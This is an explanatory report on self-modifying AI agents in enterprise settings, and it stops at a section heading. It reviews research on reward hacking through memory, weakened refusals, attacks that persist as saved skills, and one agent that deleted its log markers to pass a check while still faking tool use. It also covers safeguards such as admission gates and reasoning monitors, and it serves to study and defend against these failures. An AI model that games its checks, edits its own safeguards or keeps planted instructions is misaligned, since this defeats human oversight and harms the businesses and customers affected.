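# Self-modifying AI agents in production enterprise systems: failure modes and safeguards

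## What a self-modifying agent is and where it works

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works through a task by calling tools. It reads a file, runs a search or updates a record, then uses the result to choose the next step. Most agents start every task from the same state. A self-modifying agent makes lasting changes (self-changes) to its own model, instructions, memory, tools or workflow, so it can behave differently next month even if nobody at the company has touched it. Researchers usually call these agents "self-evolving".

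A self-modifying agent is harder to assess when it also has write access to systems that a business depends on, such as a customer database. Little evidence covers that combination. Researchers have studied self-modification mostly on benchmarks and in simulations, and the losses in live company systems reported so far involve agents not known to have modified themselves, so neither set of evidence can replace the other.

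### Three conditions

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions that a system must meet at the same time.

- Directed optimisation: some signal of success or failure steers the changes. The signal can be a score, a written critique, or just whether the task worked out. A program that appends every conversation to a file, with no judgement about what helped, doesn't qualify.
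- Persistence across sessions: the change outlives the conversation or task that produced it and shapes later ones.
- Autonomous control: the agent picks when to change and what to change, with no person approving each step. People may still set outer bounds, for example a list of files that the agent can't edit.

Plenty of familiar systems meet only some of these. The table follows the classification by Lin and colleagues.

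| Kind of system | Directed | Persistent | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no memory between conversations | no | no | no |
| Assistant that looks up stored documents, or keeps an append-only memory | no | yes | yes |
| Model that staff retrain on human ratings (InstructGPT) | yes | yes | no |
| Agent that stores critiques of its own failed attempts (Reflexion) | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent that writes and reuses its own tools (Voyager) | yes | yes | yes |
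| Agent that rewrites its own program code (Gödel Agent) | yes | yes | yes |

The last column is softer than it looks, since in some products one configuration setting moves an agent from "yes" to "no".

The first column is also open to dispute because an agent can change its behaviour without optimising anything. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which covers any agent that keeps its identity across sessions, owns lasting state that it can alter, and uses that state in later actions. A calendar assistant that stores a condition in January and acts on it in June qualifies, whether or not it ever improves. For a company worried about its records, the broader definition is often the relevant one, because an outdated stored preference can set the default values of a database call just as an "optimised" one can. The narrower definition adds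 a feedback signal, which means the agent can keep a change because it scored well, even if the change is wrong.

### A billing agent, and the company around it

This example uses an invented company that sells software to 200 customer organisations and sends them 20,000 invoices a month, about 100 each. A billing agent prepares the invoices, matches incoming payments and corrects errors. The agent is allowed to edit its own instruction file and saved scripts, write to the billing database, and open pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code that somebody else reviews and merges.

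The company runs its software in two places. Production is the live system that customers log into and that holds the real invoices. Staging is a copy where engineers try changes first, usually with made-up or masked data. After a pull request is merged, the CI/CD pipeline (continuous integration and continuous delivery) automatically builds the software, runs the tests and, if they pass, releases the result to production. In a fast-moving company, a merged change can reach every customer within minutes. A direct write to the billing database goes straight into production without a build, tests or a trial in staging, unless someone has added a check.

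Each of the 200 organisations is a tenant, meaning one of several customers whose data sit in the same system. Tenants' rows often share tables, and only an identifier on each row and the code that filters by it prevent one tenant from seeing another's invoices. Some rows are also regulated data, meaning that a law or binding standard governs how they are used, stored, changed or deleted. Card details fall under the payment industry's security standard. Tax law in many countries requires businesses to keep their invoices for years. If a tenant is a clinic, an invoice line may reveal something about a patient's health.

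Companies manage risky changes through change control, which requires each change to be proposed, tested, approved, recorded and, if necessary, reversed. Segregation of duties splits these and other sensitive steps among people, so the engineer who rewrites the refund code doesn't approve it and the clerk who enters a payment doesn't release it. Both practices assume that a change is a distinct event with an author and at least one other person who sees it. Suppose a billing agent adds a line to its instruction file at 2:00 a.m. and issues credits under the new line at 2:05. The agent alone has proposed, approved and carried out a change to billing policy, and the CI/CD pipeline has no record of it because no code was released.

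### The parts that can change

Lin and colleagues write the state of an agent at step t as a tuple of four parts:

θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

M is the model, that is, the numerical weights of the neural network. C is the agent's memory and instructions, T its tools, and W its workflow, the code that fixes which step follows which. Everything except M makes up the harness, the apparatus around the model that shapes what the agent does. An ordinary change to each part, in the billing setting, might look like this:

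- M: a nightly job retrains the weights on last month's settled invoice disputes.
- C: the agent adds a line to its instruction file, "German customers want the purchase-order number in the subject line."
- T: after matching bank transfers to invoices by hand several times, the agent saves a script that does it.
- W: the agent removes a step in which a second model call checked each invoice before dispatch, because that step seldom caught anything.

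The hypothetical agent can change C and T by itself, but it cannot retrain its model. It could propose the workflow change in a pull request, but a person would then decide whether to accept it, so that route would not meet the condition of autonomous control.

Lin and colleagues separate memory (C) from tools (T) by the form of the artefact. A note on how to issue a refund is text that the model reads, so it belongs to C, while a script that issues the refund is executable code, so it belongs to T. Likewise, a written recipe for a task belongs to C, while the code that controls the order of steps belongs to W. People can read text, compare two versions and restore the old one, whereas Lin and colleagues point out that weight changes do not permit an exact rollback.

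The parts then change according to an update rule:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

Here τₜ is the trajectory, the record of what the agent saw, did and got back during step t, and rₜ is the feedback on it. The next version of the agent depends on the current version, on what just happened, and on how well it seemed to go. Parts of the update procedure f usually sit inside θ, so the agent may be able to change them. For example, if the billing agent's instruction file contains guidance on when to save a new rule, and the agent may edit the file, then it may edit that guidance too. In the extreme case, which Lin and colleagues call "optimizer-optimizee collapse", the agent also rewrites its own safety checks, so the checks are only as dependable as the agent.

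One cycle of self-modification can be divided into five stages. In Bootstrap, engineers set up the first version of the agent. In Propose, the agent drafts a change, such as a new billing rule after a run of disputes. Evaluate scores the draft, and Commit saves it. In Serve, the altered agent works on real invoices, and the outcomes feed into the next proposal. Not every system implements all five stages, and a simple memory-writing agent can save a drafted rule without evaluating it. Commit also tends to overwrite the old version, so the previous rule is lost unless some other mechanism kept a copy.

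### Products that keep their own changes

Self-modifying agents can run outside research laboratories. Hermes, a general-purpose assistant, runs on anything from a cheap rented server to a large cluster. The maker's overview, Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, is mostly advertising for a "self-improving" agent, and the technical manual is more informative. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent writes "skills", documents that hold a procedure and sometimes scripts, after it has worked out a multi-step task, got past an error, or been corrected by the user. It can later patch or delete them. By default, it makes all these changes without human approval. If the `write_approval` setting is on, a person must accept each change before it takes effect, and Hermes no longer meets the third condition for its skills.

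Hermes runs a background review roughly every ten turns. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, this review can rewrite any skill it learns from, including skills the user wrote by hand. "Pinning" a skill protects it from deletion but not from edits. If a team keeps its skills in a shared folder and Hermes has write permission there, it can change the shared copies too. Hermes records every skill change in a ledger, with enough stored content to undo a single edit. But the ledger is "telemetry, never a gate", so a change goes through even if its ledger entry fails to save. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, but a bank's auditors would probably want Hermes to block any change it can't record.

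Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can modify itself in a milder way. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes instruction files, which people write, from "auto memory", notes that the agent writes for itself based on the user's corrections and preferences. Both load at the start of each conversation as what Anthropic calls "context, not enforced configuration". The agent's notes and any prohibitions a person writes in an instruction file can therefore influence what Claude Code does, but neither binds it. To block an action whatever the model decides, a user has to install a separate hook that runs before the tool call.

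Manuals show that a feature exists, but not how many companies have run such an agent on a production database. The best available statement on that point suggests that few have. In *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents*, a position paper from Ant Group and two universities, Yan, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe agents in large enterprise deployments as "fundamentally static". Weights, prompts and tools stay as they were on release day until engineers inspect the logs, edit something and redeploy. The team builds the infrastructure it argues for, so its diagnosis of what is missing deserves some discount, but its description of current practice seems less likely to be slanted. Yan and colleagues want enterprise agents to learn from their own work, provided that each update first passes a replay of past cases, regression tests and tenant-aware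 checks, and can be rolled back to an earlier version. Their working prototype covers only updates to model weights, and they leave memory, skills and harness edits for later.

The hypothetical billing agent therefore has more freedom than large companies normally give their agents, and about as much control over its own instructions as a default Hermes installation.

### Agent state and world state

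Agent state is the memory, rules, saved tools and, if they are trained, weights that an agent carries from one task to the next. World state is what the agent's actions have changed outside it, such as database rows, deployed code, payments and sent messages. Ding and colleagues include permissions, credentials and lists of open commitments in the state that an agent carries. They treat external effects as separate from the agent's memory, but say these effects must stay traceable to the stored records that authorised them.

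The update rule has no term of its own for the world, which enters only through the trajectory and the feedback. Writing s for world state and a for the agent's actions, a second line can run beside it:

sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ)

The actions aₜ depend on the agent's current rules, and the trajectory τₜ contains the parts of sₜ that the agent has read, so the result of each line affects the other.

Some made-up numbers show what this can do. In March, finance staff cancel the late fee on 12 invoices because the customers' bank transfers took a few days to clear. The billing agent notices and saves a rule to waive the fee whenever payment arrives within three days of the due date. In April, 600 payments arrive one to three days late, and the agent waives all 600 fees. At the end of the month it reviews how the company treats late payers and finds 612 waivers on record. No customer has complained, as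 customers seldom complain about fees they weren't charged. Waivers look like settled policy, so the agent extends the period to seven days. But 600 of those 612 records, or 98 per cent, are the agent's own work, and human judgement stands behind only 12. Nobody attacked the system and no single step looks absurd. (Lin and colleagues credit Shao and colleagues with the first experimental evidence that agents can in fact develop unsafe behaviour through accumulated experience, which goes by the name of misevolution.)

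Repairing this takes two separate steps: deleting the rule so that the agent doesn't waive the next batch of fees in May, and reinstating the 600 fees it has already waived. Similarly, undoing an edit in the Hermes ledger restores the skill files that the edit changed, but doesn't undo the messages the agent sent or the changes it made to records while the bad skill was in force. A company can restore some of those records, but can only offset others with a further transaction.

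Little research covers combining the two repairs. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on persistent agents and found 27 that offer any way to roll back decisions affected by stored state. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues caution that their collection is not exhaustive, but many of their searches targeted this kind of work, so the shortage is unlikely to result from overlooking it.

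They ask that every action carry a pointer to the stored records that justified it, which would help the invented company a good deal. Without one, the table doesn't distinguish the agent's waivers from the staff's. If each waived fee carried the identifier of the rule behind it, the finance team could find the 600 rows with a single query, and the April review could exclude them and count only the 12 decisions that people made.

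## How an agent's own changes make it worse

As the late-fee waivers showed, an agent that learns from feedback can learn only from the errors that somebody reports, and customers report some kinds of error far more often than others.

Suppose the billing agent gets 400 of its 20,000 monthly invoices wrong, half of them too high and half too low. Customers dispute 90 per cent of the overcharges but only 1 per cent of the undercharges, so the company receives 182 disputes. The agent then saves a rule that settles every doubtful discount in the customer's favour. The next month, it makes 20 overcharges and 700 undercharges, and customers dispute only 25 of them. If the company judges the rule by the number of disputes, which has fallen by 86 per cent, it will keep the rule even though errors have risen by 80 per cent.

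*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi et al., 2026) describes selection distortion, in which the test for keeping a change stays the same but is biased, so it keeps picking the wrong changes. The paper compares two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the workaround once and retains nothing. The other saves it as a skill, gets a high score for finishing the task, and uses the workaround again in later work, after the original conversation has ended.

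### Shortcuts that once earned good ratings

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) reports the first experiments on misevolution, which tested changes to all four parts of an agent. The memory experiments are the closest to the billing example. In 40 set-ups across sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the researchers gave seven language models a record of past cases, showing what the agent did and the feedback it got in each, followed by a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breaths.

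On average, 71.8 per cent of the answers were unsafe, meaning they repeated whatever had scored well before and damaged the interests of the user or the business. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the seven models, but it was still above 60 per cent. With the record removed, none of the models gave an unsafe answer. Shao and colleagues call this behaviour deployment-time reward hacking, because the agent exploits a flaw in its success signal while it is in use, with no training involved. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the experiment measures how models react to a lopsided history, not how often an agent would build one up by itself.

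In a second version of the experiment, the agent's history grew over 100 rounds with simulated users. The agent handled customer service and ran on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. Researchers tested it with ten queries every ten rounds, and its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it, and afterwards it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. Ten queries per checkpoint are too few to show much about the exact curve, but the logs do point to one specific event. A company that audits its agent monthly could pass it and then miss a rule that the agent saves the next day.

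### Practice that weakens refusals

Memory can also weaken a model's safety training, even if the stored experience is harmless. Shao and colleagues ran SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarizes its past attempts as strategies, on Qwen3-Coder-480B. It worked through SWE-bench Verified, a set of ordinary software bugs, for three rounds. They then gave it the 160 requests for malicious code in the RedCode-Gen benchmark, once with the strategies in its context and once without.

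The agent's refusals fell from 159 of 160 requests (99.4 per cent) to 87 (54.4 per cent), while the number of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 1 (0.6 per cent) to 33 (20.6 per cent). In the second test, the agent neither refused nor completed the other 40 requests. Shao and colleagues hypothesise that agents rely on past experience without checking whether it fits the present case.

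Changes to the workflow had a similar effect. A system called AFlow searched for better ways to organise a coding task, starting with a single step that wrote an answer. After 20 iterations, it had settled on a harmless-looking workflow that generated three answers independently and combined them. Refusals on the same malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and successful attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request is often the most harmful. The starting system was already poor at refusing, so this is weaker evidence than the memory result.

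Retraining produced a slower decline. In Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model sets itself coding problems and then solves them, safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps, even though the training data contained nothing openly unsafe. Another agent, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures. Afterwards, it carried out harmful instructions it used to refuse and no longer avoided phishing sites.

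The refund result matters most for the invented company, because people seldom ask a billing agent to write malware. The loss of refusals is more serious for an agent that can release code.

### Tools that outlive the task they were written for

When an agent saves a script, it also saves the assumptions of the job the script was written for. Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks to test this. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, for example one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second was similar but carried a security risk, such as an archive with a file path that would overwrite something outside the folder.

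Averaged over eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases. (The paper's introduction gives "over 76%", but that is the result for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight.) In 34.5 per cent of cases, the saved tool was itself vulnerable. In another 31 per cent, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a check that the new situation required. A scanner that inspects each tool when the agent saves it could therefore miss nearly half of the unsafe cases. The results table has no figure for agents that attempted the second task without a saved tool, so it is hard to say how much of the 65.5 per cent comes from reuse rather than ordinary careless coding.

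In a separate, hand-made example, an agent wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, including names and phone numbers, from customer data. The agent later ran the tool on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. If the billing agent wrote a script like that for a retailer and later used it on a clinic's records, the script would run without crashing and its output would look clean.

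### How much the simple fixes recovered

Shao and colleagues also tried simple remedies. For memory, they added a sentence telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the combining step to pay attention to safety.

| What the agent had changed | Measure | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
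| Memory of coding strategies | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of past ratings | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The fix recovered between a fifth and two-fifths of the loss, depending on the row. That's a worthwhile gain from one extra sentence, but both fixes only add text that the model may disregard. A round of safety training after Absolute-Zero's self-training raised one model's safety score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its score before self-training. Shao and colleagues recommend a security scan before a self-written tool is saved and a second check when the agent reuses it, but they tested neither.

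### Tests on 2026 models

All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the exercise with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, again without an attacker. The agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. It first gets ordinary tasks that reward speed or completeness, and it may edit either its instruction files, its memory procedures or its tools. After each attempt it learns whether it completed the task, but not whether it did so safely. The researchers then block further edits and give new tasks to both the agent and a copy of the original that was never allowed to change itself.

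The self-modifying agents completed 47.2 per cent of the later tasks, against 35.7 per cent for their unmodified twins. They also failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, while the twins failed in none. The twins' zero reflects how Das and colleagues built the benchmark. They kept tasks that an unmodified agent handled safely, then rewrote each one up to five times, looking for versions where only the modified agent failed. A fairer comparison counts every version they tried. The modified agents failed in 1,105 of those 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the twins in 833 (24 per cent). Even that gap comes from a search designed to widen it, so neither comparison predicts failure rates in normal use. Because the twins failed in about a quarter of these attempts, much of the danger was there before any self-change.

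Edits to tools and skills led to failures in 56 per cent of tests, against 39 per cent for instruction files and 37 per cent for memory. One agent took a tool that hid sensitive details by default and rewrote it to hide them only when the caller requested it. In the instruction files, failures often came from a new rule containing "always" or "all future", which took priority over the safety text at the top. Kimi K2.5 had the highest failure rate, at 61 per cent, and GPT 5.6 Luna the lowest, at 30 per cent. Kimi K2.5 was also the judge throughout, which is a weakness, although the researchers checked its precision and recall in that role.

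*MemEvoBench* (2026) supports the memory result with a different kind of test. It starts with an already faulty memory, and attacks succeed much less often when that memory is removed. The problem also appeared in A-MEM, a more elaborate memory system than the simple one built for the benchmark.

The effect had the same direction in all of these experiments, across several designs and two generations of models. None of them ran on a company's live system, and none measured what the failures would have cost. The next section covers how often an agent proposes harmful changes and how its behaviour shifts as rules accumulate.

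### When the agent can edit its own score

An agent can also tamper with the check itself, unlike in the earlier cases, where the check was biased or incomplete but the agent left it alone. This happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of the same name. The system rewrites a coding agent's code, tests each new version on programming tasks, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Some of its agents tended to make up tool use, reporting that they had run tests when they hadn't. The researchers set the system to work on that fault and scored each version with a check that relied on special markers in the agent's log.

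One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, although its instructions said to leave the markers alone. The agent still made up tool use, but the check could no longer detect it. This was a single episode in a research sandbox, so it doesn't show how common such tampering is. It does show that telling an agent not to touch a check is no substitute for keeping the check where the agent has no write access.

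A complete record of changes doesn't solve this either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a benchmark can log every change an agent keeps and still miss the drift, because the criterion for keeping changes may have changed too. The billing agent's proposal to drop the second check on each invoice is a mild example of the same problem. The change is an improvement by the agent's own measure, but it removes one of the checks that could show otherwise.

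### How a saved change prolongs an attack

An attacker can hide an instruction in an email that an agent reads. If the agent keeps nothing between sessions, the instruction can do damage only during that session. A self-modifying agent may save the instruction to its memory or turn it into a skill, so the attacker doesn't need to come back. Lin and colleagues describe this as compressing the usual ranks of attacker, because someone with only a user account can get the kind of lasting foothold that would normally require tampering with the software before delivery.

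*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked this process by running agents through 18 tasks, half of them malicious, and letting them save skills as they went. The researchers then deleted everything except the skill library and gave each agent three harmless tasks in a fresh session. For an attack to carry over, the agent must write the unsafe procedure into a skill, that skill must be retrieved during a later task, and the agent must follow it. The researchers recorded each of these steps separately.

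The study tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all on the model MiniMax-M2.7. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and in a fresh session 15 of them did harm that an agent without saved skills would not have done. Learning made the agent more useful on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, which is a reason to be wary of choosing a method by its usefulness score. Few companies would have an agent learn from material that is half malicious, so these counts show which agents can be affected but are little guide to how often it would happen.

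An attack can also arrive inside borrowed code. Shao and colleagues planted malicious passages in copies of eight popular open-source projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most careful of six models refused 7.28 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o refused 0.27 per cent, or one sample in 371. After an explicit instruction to assess safety first, refusals rose to 69.0 per cent for Qwen3-235B and 68.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly a third of the malicious samples still got through. (Attackers can also plant instructions in pull requests, which belongs with the build pipeline.)

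### Hermes and OpenClaw compared

Lin and colleagues tested persistence in two assistants in real use, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes has a background review that writes skills without user approval. OpenClaw is open source, and learning is an optional add-on. They prepared 40 attacks, ten each against integrity, confidentiality, availability and privacy, and ran each attack three times on both systems with GPT-5 as the model. In Hermes, they introduced each attack both through the normal installation of an external skill, which passes through a security scanner, and through the background review, which by default does not.

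All 40 attacks were saved as skills through the background review in all three runs. On the scanned route, the scanner blocked 1 of the 40 and partly detected 3 more. OpenClaw let none through because it queued every change for the user's consent.

The paper's abstract misstates the 1 in 40 as the scanner's success rate on the self-modification route, where the scanner never ran. Hermes therefore had two problems. The self-modification route skips the scanner, and the scanner misses most of these attacks when it does run, so switching it on for the background review might not help much. The paper has problems with other figures too. Its conclusion says that the scanner blocks five of eight attacks, and it lists four exposed areas for Hermes in one place and seven in another.

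"Persisted" also means only that Hermes saved the skill. The experiment didn't measure how often the saved skill later did damage, and the results of Mao and colleagues suggest that a fair share would not, since 6 of their 21 combinations produced unsafe skills that caused no later harm. OpenClaw's perfect score is similarly limited, because a queued change can do harm once somebody approves it, and nobody tested how often a busy user would.

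Lin and colleagues present the comparison as isolating the effect of the design, but the two products differ in what triggers learning, whether the agent saves text or executable code, whether it cleans its memory, and whether a person has to approve changes. The approval queue seems to explain the difference in results. When Mao and colleagues attached learning methods that wrote skills directly into OpenClaw's library, OpenClaw acquired unsafe skills too. The comparison also used Hermes's default settings, which leave the optional approval step off. Some details may be out of date. Lin and colleagues found no way to roll back skills in Hermes 0.15.1, but Nous Research's manual describes a ledger that can undo a single edit.

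### Does most of the attack surface lack a defence?

In the same paper, Lin and colleagues add groups of agents that learn from one another as a fifth module, alongside the four parts of an agent. They cross these five modules with the five stages from Bootstrap to Serve to form a matrix of 25 cells, each representing a place where an attack could enter. They rate 17 cells as critical, meaning that no effective defence exists, and 7 as high, meaning that current defences are insufficient. Only one cell has even a partial remedy.

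The paper's definition of the matrix lists the exposed interfaces and typical threats for each cell, but doesn't give scoring rules, the number of raters, or a threshold for counting a defence as effective. The matrix's colour key has five levels of severity, while the headline count uses three. The ratings look like the judgement of informed specialists, which is useful for finding gaps but can't support a figure as precise as 17 out of 25.

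At least three measured results come close to showing that a defence in one of the critical cells can bring harm down to nearly the level of an agent that doesn't modify itself, without making the agent much less useful.

SafeEvolve, a safeguard from Mao and colleagues, can be added to whatever method the agent uses to write skills. A critic model marks the unsafe passages in each new skill, and a second component can delete or narrow them but cannot add text. When the agent looks for a skill for a later task, the system ranks candidates by usefulness minus risk, and it retires skills that have led to harm. On OpenClaw this cut harm in the fresh session from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent. The basic version also removed some steps that later harmless tasks needed. A variant that replays harmless tasks before accepting a repair kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent and still lowered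 harm by 16 points. These results don't cover attackers who know about the safeguard and adapt to it, which would be a harder test.

Das and colleagues tested a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before the agent answers. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent of those from changed tools, where the flaw is in the tool's code and the reasoning can look harmless. The monitor needs access to the model's raw reasoning, which some providers withhold.

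The third is OpenClaw's approval queue, which held back all 40 attacks and comes from the same paper that makes the claim. This result may be consistent with the matrix because the paper doesn't define an agent as self-evolving if a person must approve each change. Under that definition, human approval can't count as a defence for a self-evolving agent, however well it works. The claim is more defensible if it is limited to agents that change themselves without anyone's approval. For those agents, nobody has yet shown a defence that holds up in most of the places where an attack could enter. A company that is free to require approval has more options than the matrix implies.

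Lin and colleagues rate the workflow row at the highest severity throughout, but this risk also depends on a design choice, namely whether the agent can modify its own safety checks. They argue that an agent able to rewrite these checks will tend to weaken them, since checks take time and reduce scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine episode fits that argument. But they also recommend putting critical constraints where the agent can't modify them, and the pull-request rule already does that for the billing agent's second invoice check.

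## Testing a self-change before it is kept

An admission gate is a separate program that decides whether to keep an agent's self-change. The agent may propose any rule, but it can't edit the gate, which tests the rule on past cases and then saves or discards it. This separation matters most for changes to the gate itself. Gong and colleagues point out that an unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, whereas a weaker procedure for admitting skills affects many later updates.

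### One rule passing through a gate

The billing agent in the previous section saved a rule that settled every doubtful discount in the customer's favour. With a gate in place, the same proposal would go through these steps:

1. The agent writes the rule in a holding area and names the failure that prompted it, in this case invoices that were too high.
2. The gate selects stored invoices that show this failure, along with some protected cases, which are invoices the agent got right.
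3. A copy of the agent, cut off from the live system, prepares all of them again under the new rule.
4. The gate compares the new results with the old. It saves the rule only if the target failure has become rarer and the damage to protected cases stays within a stated tolerance (the non-regression condition).
5. The gate records the test and the verdict, including for rules it rejects.

In the invented figures, the rule cut overcharges from 200 to 20, so it would easily pass the improvement test. But the total number of wrong invoices rose from 400 to 720. The rule must have introduced errors into at least 320 of the 19,600 invoices that had been correct, or 1.6 per cent, so a gate with a tolerance of 0.5 per cent would reject it. The gate can detect those errors only if somebody has worked out the correct contents of each invoice, which the dispute log can't supply.

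Some systems use the word "gate" for a much weaker check. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), the "regression gate" is a language model that compares the old and new versions of a skill and scores whether the useful rules have been kept. It doesn't rerun any tasks, so it can detect a deleted rule but may miss a well-written rule that works badly. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which a lesson must help on other tasks, withstand attempts to refute it, and not break tasks the agent has already solved.

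### The self-healing harness

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, put a replay gate around agents that write their own rules. A scoring service rates the agent's work after every turn. When a score stalls or drops, the service posts a notice, and the agent can read it, inspect what went wrong and write a rule. The gate then replays up to three stored sessions with the same failure and up to two protected ones. All scores run from 0 to 1 and cover things such as task completion and correct tool calls. Writing Δ for the replay score minus the score recorded the first time, the gate keeps a rule if both of these hold:

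Δ(target metric) ≥ 0.05 on at least one failure case

Δ(every metric) > −0.05 on every replayed case

One violation of the second condition sinks the rule, however much it improves the target.

When replay isn't possible, the gate runs a forward trial over the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure disappears or its rate drops by at least 0.05. If there is no earlier record, the gate uses a prior failure rate of 100%, so one clean session out of three is enough to keep the rule. The trial does not check protected cases. The rule must also be in force during the trial for its effect to be measured, so a billing department's customers would receive invoices prepared under a rule that nobody had yet accepted.

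Tayebati and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) on four sets of tasks: everyday apps, command-line work, airline customer service and retail customer service. They ran each combination with and without the harness, which gave 16 pairs. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the gate kept 1,244 and rejected 1,062. It rejected 383 of these based on replay. Of those 383 rules, 211 (55 per cent) had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that worked before. A gate that checked only for improvement would have kept all 211.

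Another 420 rules passed replay, so the 211 are about a quarter of all replay decisions. The true share of harmful proposals could be higher, because two protected cases could miss some harm. It could also be lower, because the gate compares a single replay under the new rule with the original score, without replaying the session under the old rules. Failure cases are stored because they scored badly, and metrics are protected because they scored well. On a second attempt, bad scores tend to rise and good ones to fall even if nothing has changed, so a rule with no effect could sometimes seem to improve failure cases and harm protected metrics. Tayebati and colleagues accept that a difference near the margin may be chance, and they didn't repeat replays to see how often they got the same verdict.

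While building Cortex, a gate for Claude Code's rules and skills, Giampieri (2026) tested the same instructions twice on the same tasks and got results that differed by 3.3 percentage points. Cortex therefore runs each task several times with the new text and several times without it.

It is also unclear how many of the 1,244 kept rules were ever tested on a protected case. Tayebati and colleagues say that forward trials decided every verdict that replay did not. That would be 1,433 rules outside the command-line tasks, but they log only 439 forward-trial events there.

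### What the harness gained and cost

The harness raised the task-completion score in all 16 pairs, but only two of the 16 confidence intervals exclude zero. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 0.701 to 0.723 on the everyday apps, and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 0.032 in retail customer service. Any one of the other 14 gains could easily be due to chance, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce 14 gains and no losses.

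The experiment compares the whole harness, including its notices, rule-writing and retrieval, with an agent that has none of these, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. The most important test for gates would use an agent that writes rules in the same way but keeps each one immediately. The researchers designed that arm but didn't run it. The experiment therefore shows that agents often propose rules with side effects, but not that blocking those rules made the agents better.

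Spending on models rose from $177.06 to $304.36 across all runs, a factor of 1.72. The slowdown was worse, because the agent waits for its scores after every turn. The paper's text reports that tasks took 1.7 to 7 times as long, but its table includes a run that went from 20 to 175 seconds per task, nearly nine times as long. That delay could be acceptable for an overnight invoice run, but probably not for a customer waiting in a chat window. Capital One, where one of the researchers works, states that it doesn't use the method and has no plans to.

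### Two gates, one stream of proposals

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison because it keeps the method of proposing edits the same and changes only the gate. Its baseline is the common rule of keeping an edit if it raises the average score on a validation set. Across five benchmarks and four open models, edits kept under that rule caused the agent to fail 2.5 to 42.8 per cent of the items it had already solved using its skill file.

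An average can't reveal this. Let w be the number of items that an edit fixes and ℓ the number it breaks. The baseline accepts any edit with w > ℓ, so 31 repairs and 30 breakages count as progress. SAGE looks at the items one by one and sets three conditions:

w − λℓ > 0

p(w, ℓ) < α

ℓ / n ≤ τ

n is the number of items solved before the edit, and τ is the largest share of them that the edit may break. The weight λ is at least 1, so a broken item counts at least as much as a repaired one. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this lopsided by luck alone. With λ = 1, it is calculated as if a coin toss decided whether each changed item was repaired or broken. Eight repairs and no breakages would come up once in 256 tries, which is convincing, but five or more repairs out of eight would come up 36 per cent of the time.

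The p-value condition guards against the Optimizer's Curse, in which the best-scoring candidate out of many usually owes part of its score to luck. If a useless edit has a 40 per cent chance of scoring higher by accident, an agent that tries ten such edits has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that appears to work.

SAGE lowered the rate of broken items in 19 of the 20 combinations and tied in the other, as expected from a gate that tests for broken items. The final scores are more persuasive, since SAGE had the highest in all 20 and raised the score on one mathematics benchmark from 34.15 to 48.78. Both arms had some kind of gate, but *GUARD* (2026) reports results without one. On simulated office systems that included human resources, customer service and IT support, changes kept without a test caused negative transfer, meaning that lessons from earlier tasks made the agent worse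 at others.

### A lender's screening check, with and without a gate

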